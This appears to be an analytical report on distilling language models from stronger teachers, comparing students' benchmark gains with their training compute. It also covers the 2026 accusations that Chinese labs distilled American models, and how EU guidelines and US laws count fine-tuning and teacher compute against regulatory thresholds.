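Two years before R1, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) concluded that distillation from a stronger model hardly worked. Several groups had fine-tuned open models on answers from ChatGPT and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues tested this claim with base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data.

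Crowdworkers rated about 70% of their models' outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks of knowledge and programming, models trained on a broad mix of conversations did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. They had learned to sound like ChatGPT, using lists about as often and raising the share of answers in an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. Crowdworkers without specialist knowledge did not notice that many of the confident answers were wrong.

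Gudibande and colleagues explained the failure with reasoning close to the compute-ratio test. They argued that ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than the open models had, and that imitation data a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data should not be expected to make up the difference. They found that moving to a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data, and recommended building better base models instead.

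DeepSeek's students are a counterexample to the general argument. The 32B student trained on about 4,000 times less text than its base model had (counting the text once), and its AIME score still rose by 68 points. Several things had changed since 2023:

- The base models were much stronger.
- The teacher wrote out its reasoning, including its checks and corrections, where ChatGPT had mostly given finished answers.
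- DeepSeek threw out the wrong answers to its reasoning questions.
- Three quarters of the samples were in mathematics and code, the subjects of most of the tests.
- There were nearly 30 times as many tokens as in the largest imitation set of 2023.

No experiment separates all of these, but the amount of data was probably not decisive, since Hu and colleagues improved Qwen2.5-32B greatly on AIME with only 920 traces. The choice of subjects fits the 2023 results well. Gudibande and colleagues also found that imitation worked when the data closely matched the test, and that finding has held up better than the claim in their paper's title.

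### Skills and facts

The matching data in that experiment were 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, written to resemble Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The table shows the scores on that test:

| Model | Base model | Broad conversations | Matching questions | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 |

Six thousand questions can cover only a tiny part of the material that could be on the test, so most of the improvement probably came from learning to give short, direct answers from knowledge the models already had. Gudibande and colleagues take a similar view of fine-tuning in general, and add that training a model to give answers outside its knowledge may teach it to guess.

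A small dataset can teach skills more easily than facts, because the student can use a skill, such as checking each step of a proof, on problems that the dataset does not contain. Facts such as the dates of treaties have to be learned one by one. DeepSeek's smallest student, for example, solves 83.9% of MATH-500, but in the Qwen team's tests it scored 27.1% on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions with four options each, where guessing would give 25%. The low C-Eval score may be partly because the student's base model specialises in mathematics.

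Fine-tuning can teach facts if the training text contains them. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B, an already instruction-tuned model, on internal company documents that the model could not have seen before. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 43%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 45%. Training on a mixture of 70% documents and 30% ordinary chat instead gave 36% on the document questions and 79% on instruction-following. Finally, the company used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher for on-policy distillation, which raised instruction-following to 83% and the document score to 41%.

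The documents supplied the facts, and the distillation restored a way of behaving. On-policy distillation could hardly have supplied the facts, because the teacher can only score what the student writes, and a student will almost never write a fact it hasn't seen. Teaching a small model a large body of specialist knowledge therefore requires text that contains the knowledge, and probably a lot of text.

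### Distillation on the student's own outputs

For skills, on-policy distillation has become a standard method. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the model families whose developers use it. The most quoted comparison with RL is the Qwen team's. It took an 8B model that had already trained on teachers' outputs and continued in two ways, using only mathematics and code problems. The figures in brackets are pass@64:

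| 8B model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 (90.0) | 42.8 (83.3) | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| After RL | 67.6 (90.0) | 55.5 (83.3) | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| After on-policy distillation | 74.4 (93.3) | 65.5 (86.7) | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better than RL on every test, using a tenth of the GPU hours. The Qwen team also concludes from the pass@64 scores that distillation extended what the model could do and RL did not. The scores are weak evidence for this, since each 3.3-point rise is one problem out of 30.

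The *Qwen3 Technical Report* does not specify whether the 1,800 hours include running the teacher. They almost certainly do not include training it, and the Qwen team's teachers for its small models, Qwen3-32B and a larger model, had themselves been trained with RL.

Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with a clearer count. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 problems with teacher-written solutions, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024, and then compared two ways of getting to 70%:

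| Training | AIME 2024 | Teacher's FLOP | Student's FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 400,000 problems | 60% | 8.5 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Then continuing to 2 million (extrapolated) | about 70% | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 70% | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

The company reports that on-policy distillation used 9 to 30 times less compute, depending on whether the count includes the teacher writing its solutions. On-policy distillation took 1.66 × 10²⁰ FLOP for student and teacher together. The student in the second row took 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 9 times as much. This is the right comparison if somebody has already published the teacher's solutions. Writing them took the teacher another 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which raises the ratio to 30. Both ratios are estimates, because the company extrapolated the second row from the trend in the first 400,000 problems instead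 of carrying out the full run. Neither ratio includes the compute used to train the teacher.

Pretraining Qwen3-8B-Base took about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. All the compute spent on the student after pretraining to bring it to 70% was therefore about 0.03% of its pretraining compute, or 0.08% including the compute used to run the teachers.

Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. RL took 70 steps, and the copy matched the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10, with 50 to 100 times less compute. Distillation took less compute because the copy didn't have to search by trial and error and got feedback from the teacher on every token. RL gives a model little more than one piece of information per attempt, whether the answer was right. If the teacher's RL run is included, the copy took slightly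 more compute in total than the teacher.

The copy came close to the teacher even when it practised on a single problem, a calculus limit, which it attempted 5,120 times. One problem cannot contain much mathematics, so the teacher must have passed on mostly a way of working that the base model could already carry out once it was steered towards it. When teacher and student share their pretraining, distillation can look very much like the "bringing out" that defenders of the ceiling have in mind.

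### How strong should the teacher be?

Thinking Machines says it used Qwen3-8B as the teacher in its 70% run because it worked slightly better than Qwen3-32B, though it calculated the compute as if it had used the larger model. Two papers from 2026 suggest that this result was not due to chance. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* finds that a larger teacher raises the student's best score only until the teacher is about as large as the student, and that among teachers with equal scores, smaller ones are better. In *Beyond Passive Imitation*, a 1.7B student learned about as much from a 4B teacher as from a 14B one.

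The same scaling study also trained students larger than their teachers, and in every such pair the student's best score was higher than the teacher's. So the teacher does not set a strict upper limit, and the result also depends on the student. This supports the claim that a base model has a ceiling, at least as far as size is concerned. It also means that a small model trained with RL can improve a much larger one, which makes the teacher's compute an even worse predictor of how much the student will gain.

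Some of the capacity gap may come from the method and not from the student. *SOD* (2026), a study of small models that use tools, found that under standard on-policy distillation a 0.6B student did noticeably worse with a 14B teacher than with a 4B one. A modified method gives less weight to steps where the student has strayed too far from what the teacher would write for the teacher's scores to be reliable. With that change, the 14B teacher was better for both the 0.6B student and a 1.7B student. Measuring the 0.6B student's limit with the standard method would therefore have given too low an estimate.

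## Does an old base model keep improving as better teachers appear?

Any estimate of what a base model can absorb depends on the teachers available at the time, and the compute-ratio test does not account for this. If pretraining fixed the ceiling, a teacher that appears a year later should not change it. Developers have in effect tested this by using newer teachers with the same base models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, released in September 2024.

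### One base model, five teachers

Qwen2.5-32B is the clearest case. DeepSeek distilled R1 into it in January 2025. A few months later, Tian, Ji and colleagues (*Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, 2025) fine-tuned three copies of it on answers to the same 1.89 million questions, using a different teacher for each copy. The teachers were R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, and AM-Thinking-v1, a 32B reasoning model built by the same team. In July, NVIDIA released a student trained on 5 million responses from R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1. Its scores are in NVIDIA's model card *OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B*, which covers the whole family.

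| Teacher of Qwen2.5-32B | Samples | Student-side compute, FLOP | Compute ratio | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev2 (R1's precursor) | 0.8 million | 1.7–2.5 × 10²¹ | 0.05–0.07% | 72.6 | 49.6 |
| R1 | 1.89 million | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 0.08% | 70.9 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 1.89 million | 3.1 × 10²¹ | 0.09% | 79.4 | 62.2 |
| AM-Thinking-v1 | 1.89 million | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 0.08% | 84.3 | 72.2 |
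| R1-0528 | 5 million | 5–29 × 10²¹ | 0.1–0.8% | 89.2 | 84.0 |

The compute estimates assume 32.5 billion parameters and 18 trillion pretraining tokens, as before. The three middle rows use the average sample lengths that Tian and colleagues report (3,757 to 4,197 tokens) and their two epochs. NVIDIA's model card gives neither the average sample length nor the number of epochs, so the last row assumes 5,000 to 10,000 tokens per sample and one to three epochs. Even if every sample had filled the 64,000-token limit, one epoch would have used less than 2% of the pretraining compute.

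The best AIME 2025 score in the table rose by 34 points in six months, with no change to the base model. By July, it was clear that the score of DeepSeek's student was far too low an estimate of Qwen2.5-32B's limit. The ceiling itself may have been the same all along, but the compute ratio could not show how far the estimate would have to rise.

The 7B model improves in the same way with much smaller datasets. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of open datasets and the students trained on them. The first four students below started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned. NVIDIA says its student started from Qwen2.5-7B.

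| Teacher of the 7B model | Samples | Compute for one epoch, FLOP | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | – | – | 15.0 | 8.0 | 24.6 |
| R1 | 17,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 |
| R1 | 114,000 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 |
| R1 | 1 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 1.2 million | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 |
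| R1-0528 | 5 million | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 84.7 | 78.2 | 61.1 |

These compute figures are rougher because they assume 7 billion parameters and 5,000 tokens per sample throughout. One epoch then takes between 0.0005% and 0.14% of pretraining compute. Training on the smallest set did not improve AIME 2024 scores.

### A better teacher or more data?

The last row of each table has both a newer teacher and several times as many samples, so we can't tell which one mattered. The experiment by Tian and colleagues can show whether the teacher mattered, because all three students had the same base model, questions and number of epochs. The researchers also had each teacher retry each question until an automatic check accepted the answer, so the students did not differ in how many wrong answers they studied.

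AM-Thinking-v1's student beat R1's by 13 points on AIME 2024, 19 on AIME 2025 and 9 on LiveCodeBench, at the same compute ratio. Counting the compute for writing the accepted answers wouldn't have predicted this either. By the usual rule it comes to about 5.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP for R1, 4.6 × 10²⁰ for AM-Thinking-v1 and 3.5 × 10²⁰ for the Qwen3 model, which has only 22 billion active parameters. (The number of rejected answers is unknown.)

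Several details weaken the result slightly. The team compared its own model with two rivals, using a learning rate and a prompt carried over from its earlier work. Its model's student also wrote longer answers on AIME 2024, averaging 15,274 tokens against 11,854 for R1's student. Length doesn't fully explain the scores, though, because R1's student wrote more on LiveCodeBench, 30,731 tokens per problem against 23,427, and still scored lower. The ranking of teachers also depends on the test, since the Qwen3 model's student was well ahead of R1's on AIME but slightly behind it on MATH-500.

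More data from the same teacher seems to help little beyond a certain point. R1's student in this experiment had more than twice as many samples as DeepSeek's original student but scored about the same, two points lower on AIME 2024 and three points higher on AIME 2025. A third 32B student, which Guha and colleagues trained on their set of a million samples, roughly matched DeepSeek's and beat it by 6 points on AIME 2025. With traces from R1 and its precursor, Qwen2.5-32B therefore seems to level off at around 70% on AIME 2024 and 50–55% on AIME 2025. I would not rely on this too heavily, because the mixtures differ. Only 30% of the questions in this experiment's set were mathematics, about 560,000 against DeepSeek's 395,000, so the relevant data grew by much less than the total.

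More data helps when the dataset is small. R1 was the teacher for the first three 7B students, and their AIME 2024 score rose from 14% to 61% as the dataset grew from 17,000 samples to a million. But the questions also changed as the dataset grew, and they matter a lot. In controlled runs of 31,600 samples each, with R1 writing all the answers, the average score across eight benchmarks ranged from 21.6% to 38.8% depending on the source of the programming questions. Doubling the number of maths answers to 63,200, with nothing else changed, raised the average from 41.6% to 41.9%.

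Students had more room to improve in code than in mathematics. NVIDIA's *OpenCodeReasoning Nemotron 32B* compares students on LiveCodeBench, where DeepSeek's 14B student scored 51.3% and a 14B student trained on a much larger set of R1's programming solutions scored 57.7%. R1 scored 65.6%. Only a quarter of DeepSeek's samples were code, so its students had probably not learned all they could about programming from R1.

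Together, these results suggest that most of the gain up to roughly a million samples comes from well-chosen questions and more samples. Beyond that point, at least in competition mathematics, switching to a different teacher seems to help more than adding samples from the old one.

### A better teacher need not be a stronger model

Guha and colleagues also compared teachers, again with 31,600 samples per run. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1 for both mathematics questions (an average of 44.2% against 41.6%) and code questions (44.2% against 42.3%). Yet R1 is the stronger model on several of the same benchmarks, by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. A third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, was far worse than both, and students trained on its answers to code questions scored close to zero on programming.

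One possible reason is that some teachers write text that is easier for the student to learn. Tian and colleagues used a separate 32B model to measure the perplexity of each teacher's answers. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a value of 2.5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. AM-Thinking-v1's answers had the lowest average perplexity at 2.5, compared with 2.9 for R1's and 3.0 for the Qwen3 model's. This could explain why AM-Thinking-v1's student did best, but not why the Qwen3 model's student beat R1's on AIME, since the Qwen3 model's answers were the hardest to predict.

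An old base model can therefore improve even if no one builds a more capable model. This makes the next gain harder to forecast, because tracking the strongest models' scores would not have identified QwQ-32B or AM-Thinking-v1.

### Where the series flattens

NVIDIA trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 on R1-0528's responses, with no RL:

| Student | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Humanity's Last Exam |
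|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 55.5 | 45.6 | 31.5 | 31.6 | 28.6 | 5.5 |
| 7B | 84.7 | 78.2 | 63.5 | 61.1 | 63.3 | 8.3 |
| 14B | 87.8 | 82.0 | 71.2 | 71.6 | 67.8 | 10.1 |
| 32B | 89.2 | 84.0 | 73.8 | 73.1 | 70.2 | 11.9 |

HMMT is a harder school mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of specialist questions from many disciplines.

AIME 2024 leaves little room to measure gains from a better teacher. With a majority vote over 64 answers, the 7B, 14B and 32B students all reach 93.3%, or 28 of the 30 problems. There is still room on HMMT, where the 32B student solves 73.8% of problems in a single attempt. It reaches 96.7% when it generates many solutions and picks the best one itself. According to NVIDIA, in that mode it surpasses OpenAI's o3 at its high setting on mathematics and coding benchmarks.

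In programming, the 32B student may be close to its teacher. NVIDIA's *OpenCodeReasoning Nemotron 1.1 32B* reports a score of 73.4% for R1-0528 on an overlapping set of LiveCodeBench problems, about 3 points above the student's 70.2%. Improving the student much more would probably take a stronger teacher or some RL.

The smallest student looked very limited in January 2025. DeepSeek's 1.5B student scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, even though it started from a model specialised in mathematics. NVIDIA's later 1.5B student started from the general version and scored 55.5%. Model size still limits performance, since scores drop from 7B to 1.5B on every test, but the limit at 1.5B was much higher than the first attempt suggested.

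Scores in the series have barely moved on Humanity's Last Exam. On its multiple-choice questions, Guha and colleagues measured 12.7% for the untouched Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 10.2% for their best 7B student, which had gained 54 points on AIME 2024. Training on a million reasoning traces did not improve performance on questions that depend on specialist knowledge. GPQA Diamond requires both knowledge and long calculation, and gains on it fall between those on AIME and Humanity's Last Exam. The 7B model's GPQA Diamond score has risen with every new dataset.

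Published results for Qwen2.5 seem to stop at teachers from 2025. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) still used Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B as students in January 2026, but its newest teachers were R1-0528, gpt-oss-120b and a July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested a 2026 teacher. 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real bugs in software projects. The article does not give the student's base model or its score before this training, so the result cannot extend either table. The Qwen2.5 results may stop at 2025 teachers because the model has little left to gain, or because developers have moved on to newer base models.

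### Who can get a stronger teacher?

Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight teacher. At one byte per parameter, R1-0528's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold. A 32B teacher such as QwQ-32B needs about 65 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on one such chip. The computation is modest. Generating five million responses of 5,000 tokens with R1-0528 would take about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, well under half of what it takes to train a 32B student on them for one epoch.

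Many fine-tuners do not need to run the teacher. NVIDIA has published its training data, as have Guha and colleagues, and Tian and colleagues have released the answers from AM-Thinking-v1 and the Qwen3 model. Anyone can fine-tune any open base model on these datasets, including a model that its developers assessed before the teacher existed.

Developers of closed teachers sell outputs but keep the weights, and they usually forbid customers to train competing models on those outputs. A Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), examined these restrictions. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict doing so without permission. Distillation is not in itself illegal.

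Closed developers also often withhold the full reasoning trace and show only a summary. In Anthropic's test, a student trained on summaries of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning scored 71.8%, 8.6 points less than the student trained on the full reasoning. So hiding the trace reduces what a student learns, but the student trained on summaries still scored high.

Final answers can be useful too. Reuters describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

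### The disputes of 2026

During 2026, American companies and agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling closed models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from February, attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three companies. In September the company published larger figures, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) collects:

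| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it | Period |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reported in February |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reported in February |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | reported in February |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
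| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |

The rows are hard to compare because they cover such different periods. In June, Anthropic told the US Senate about 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. The later total is five times as large and covers a partly overlapping period.

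Anthropic said in February that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to the newer teacher within 24 hours. However, among the September cases, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports only one distillation case that involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, the strongest Claude models.

OpenAI was slower than the US government to accuse Moonshot. In July, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, the White House accused the company of large-scale distillation. Hours later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). By 30 September, OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab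 of distilling models*). Three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, had by then named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory.

The three companies that Anthropic named in February had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. China's Ministry of Commerce answered later accusations in a statement on Kimi K3, which CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry called the accusations "groundless and legally unsound" and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese company SenseTime, calls distillation a common way to compress models and attributes the accusations to anxiety about losing technological dominance.

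### How much does distillation explain?

Even if Chinese companies distilled American models, there is little evidence about how much they gained from it. Anthropic wrote in February that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, describing distillation as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All of them have an interest in the answer. Anthropic, for example, uses its claim to argue for export controls on chips.

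We can't answer this question from exchange counts. The 150,000 exchanges first attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of the number of samples used to train its R1 students, but even a small number of samples can matter. Hu and colleagues needed only 920 traces to greatly improve Qwen2.5-32B's AIME scores. If every one of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges became a 5,000-token training sample, one epoch would be 755 billion tokens, about 4% of the 18 trillion assumed for Qwen2.5. Even the largest campaign on record would therefore give a low compute ratio, however much it contributed to the model's performance.

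Some exchanges are used for RL rather than as text for a student to imitate. According to Anthropic, some of the traffic had Claude grade answers for RL, and companies also collect RL tasks this way. A model trained with those grades or tasks would have benefited from Claude without copying its reasoning.

A comparison between companies that distil and companies that do not would be more informative. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred the company's researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted that this would slow its progress. Nobody has measured the ban's actual effect.

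Anthropic's countermeasures may provide a better test. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, October 2026) says early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90 to 99% less data from Claude. If Chinese developers have kept up mainly by distilling closed models, they should start to fall behind, unless they can replace Claude with another closed teacher or an open one.

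## How do laws and guidelines count a teacher's compute?

Lawmakers often use training compute to decide which AI models need extra rules, partly because a developer can estimate it before training begins. The European Commission has published the most detailed instructions for counting it, and they exclude the compute used to train a teacher. The laws enacted in California and New York also leave it out, although New York first passed a version that covered some models distilled from very large ones.

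### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. The Act does not specify when a second company that fine-tunes the model becomes the provider of the modified model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when this happens. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission enforces this part of the Act and intends to follow them.

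The Commission considers the second company a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative criterion, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. This is close to the compute-ratio test, since both treat a low ratio as a sign that the model has not changed much.

The Commission chose a fraction because the same extra data takes more compute to train on when the model is larger. A fixed number of FLOP would therefore treat large and small models differently. This reasoning works well for student-side compute, as the nearly identical ratios of R1's students show. It would not work if the count included the teacher's training compute, which does not grow with the student's size.

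If a company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP for most models and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

For most models, crossing the threshold means only that the new provider must document its changes, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data it used. If it releases the model under a free and open-source licence, it can skip the documentation. Only providers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce those risks.

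In April 2026, the European Commission's *General FAQ* still stated the rule and described such cases as exceptional. The Commission has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

### What goes into the EU's count

An annex to the guidelines defines training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's weights. For a model with systemic risk, and for checking whether a model has crossed the 10²⁵ line, it is a broader cumulative total. As a general rule, this total should include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, but the annex lists exceptions:

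| Compute used for | Included for models without systemic risk? | Included in the cumulative total? |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's weights | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded outputs | No | Yes |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No | No |
| Training the teacher | No | No |

The Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts toward the cumulative total, because the developer needed all of them to find the best 10. Public synthetic data is exempt because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. The Commission gives no reason for excluding the compute used to train the teacher. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with the general rule, since the choice of teacher can greatly affect what a student learns.

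A developer that starts from existing weights must add the compute used to train them to the cumulative total. R1 started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so its total includes DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute, but the total for a Qwen student trained on text generated by R1's precursor does not.

A developer could apparently also generate millions of traces, put them online and leave the compute used to generate them out of its count, because the exemption for public data isn't limited to data that other people published.

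### The rule applied to R1's students

The starting models of all six students were below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the narrower definition applies to them. The table shows the result for two students and what would happen if the Commission counted more:

| Compute included | 1.5B student | 32B student | More than a third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student-side compute (the actual rule) | 0.05–0.07% | 0.05–0.07% | No |
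| Plus sampling compute | 0.2–11% | 0.06–0.6% | No |
| Plus R1's other post-training | about 6%, at most 320% | about 0.3%, at most 15% | Probably not for the 1.5B, no for the 32B |
| Plus DeepSeek-V3's pretraining | 2,000–2,400% | 94–109% | Yes |

In the third row, the lower figures are much more plausible than the maximums, which assume the chips ran at peak speed. The result for both students therefore depends on DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, and uncertainty about discarded samples doesn't change it.

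Under the actual rule, DeepSeek would not count as the provider of a modified Qwen2.5-32B, even though the model's AIME 2024 score rose by 68 points. It is hard to deny that this was a significant change in capability, which the criterion is supposed to detect. The guidelines might allow a different answer, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the Commission promises to assess each case individually. The FAQ is stricter and says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third.

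Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that some institutions have quickly and materially changed the capabilities of open-weight models by fine-tuning them with modest datasets and far less than a third of the compute.

If Alibaba had distilled R1 into its own Qwen2.5-32B, the one-third rule would not have applied, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle.

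Whether the teacher's compute counts could also matter for the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The 70B student started from a model whose pretraining took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and without the teacher's training it is well below that threshold. Adding the compute from the teacher's lineage would bring the total to between 9.6 × 10²⁴ and 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is right at the threshold.

### A stricter draft

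In April 2025, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had initially proposed a fixed threshold. Under its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a company would have become a provider if it used more than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to modify a general-purpose model.

Some distillers would have crossed that threshold even if they counted only student-side compute. Training the 32B student took at most 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would have kept it just below. The 70B student took between 3.6 and 5.4 × 10²¹ and would have crossed. So would NVIDIA's later 32B student, which learned from R1-0528 and took an estimated 5 to 29 × 10²¹. But whether a student crosses a fixed threshold depends heavily on its size. The 1.5B student used the same data as the 70B student and would have been far below the threshold.

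The final rule is much more permissive than the draft for large models. Its threshold for Qwen2.5-32B, a third of the model's pretraining compute, is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 400 times the draft's threshold.

### American laws and bills

American lawmakers have mostly set thresholds on a model's total compute, usually at 10²⁶ FLOP. They have treated fine-tuning and distillation in several ways:

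| Text | Main threshold | Fine-tuning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, later rescinded) | 10²⁶ operations | Unclear | Not mentioned |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | A separate threshold, only for models already covered | Not named |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Not in the definition | Covered if the teacher is a frontier model and the cost exceeds $5 million |
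| California's SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Added to the original run | Not named |

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines the first two. The executive order required developers to report on models above the threshold, but did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted towards it. SB 1047 would have covered a model made by fine-tuning an already covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. That minimum is 30% of the original compute for a model that had just reached 10²⁶ operations, which is close to the EU's one-third, but only 3% for a model trained with ten times as much compute.

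SB 1047 had a gap below its main threshold, because fine-tuning compute apparently did not count unless the starting model was already covered. A student that started from a small base model would have stayed outside the bill even if its teacher was a covered model, since the student was not a copy of that teacher.

New York tried to address distillation directly in a 2025 bill. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the bill defined a frontier model as either a model that met the usual compute threshold or one produced by applying "knowledge distillation" to a frontier model, provided the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Regulators would have needed to know whether the teacher was a frontier model, but they would not have had to add its compute to the student's.

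If the $5 million condition referred to the cost of the distillation run, the clause would have missed the short, cheap runs that make distillation a problem for compute thresholds. At DeepSeek's price of $2 per GPU hour and its pretraining speed, $5 million buys about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what it took to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Three epochs of fine-tuning for the 32B student would cost about $3,600.

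The definition of distillation was also narrow, covering only supervised learning in which a larger model, or its output, trains a smaller one to similar or equivalent capabilities. It would have excluded a student as large as its teacher, and a developer using on-policy distillation could have argued that its method was closer to RL than to supervised learning.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it in December after negotiating changes that became law on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The changes removed the distillation clause. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the new definition of a frontier model copies the one in California's SB 53 almost word for word. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

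The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, RL or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an existing model. It does not list synthetic data or a teacher separately. Cooley points out that fine-tuning could push a model over the compute threshold even if its pretraining did not, and advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

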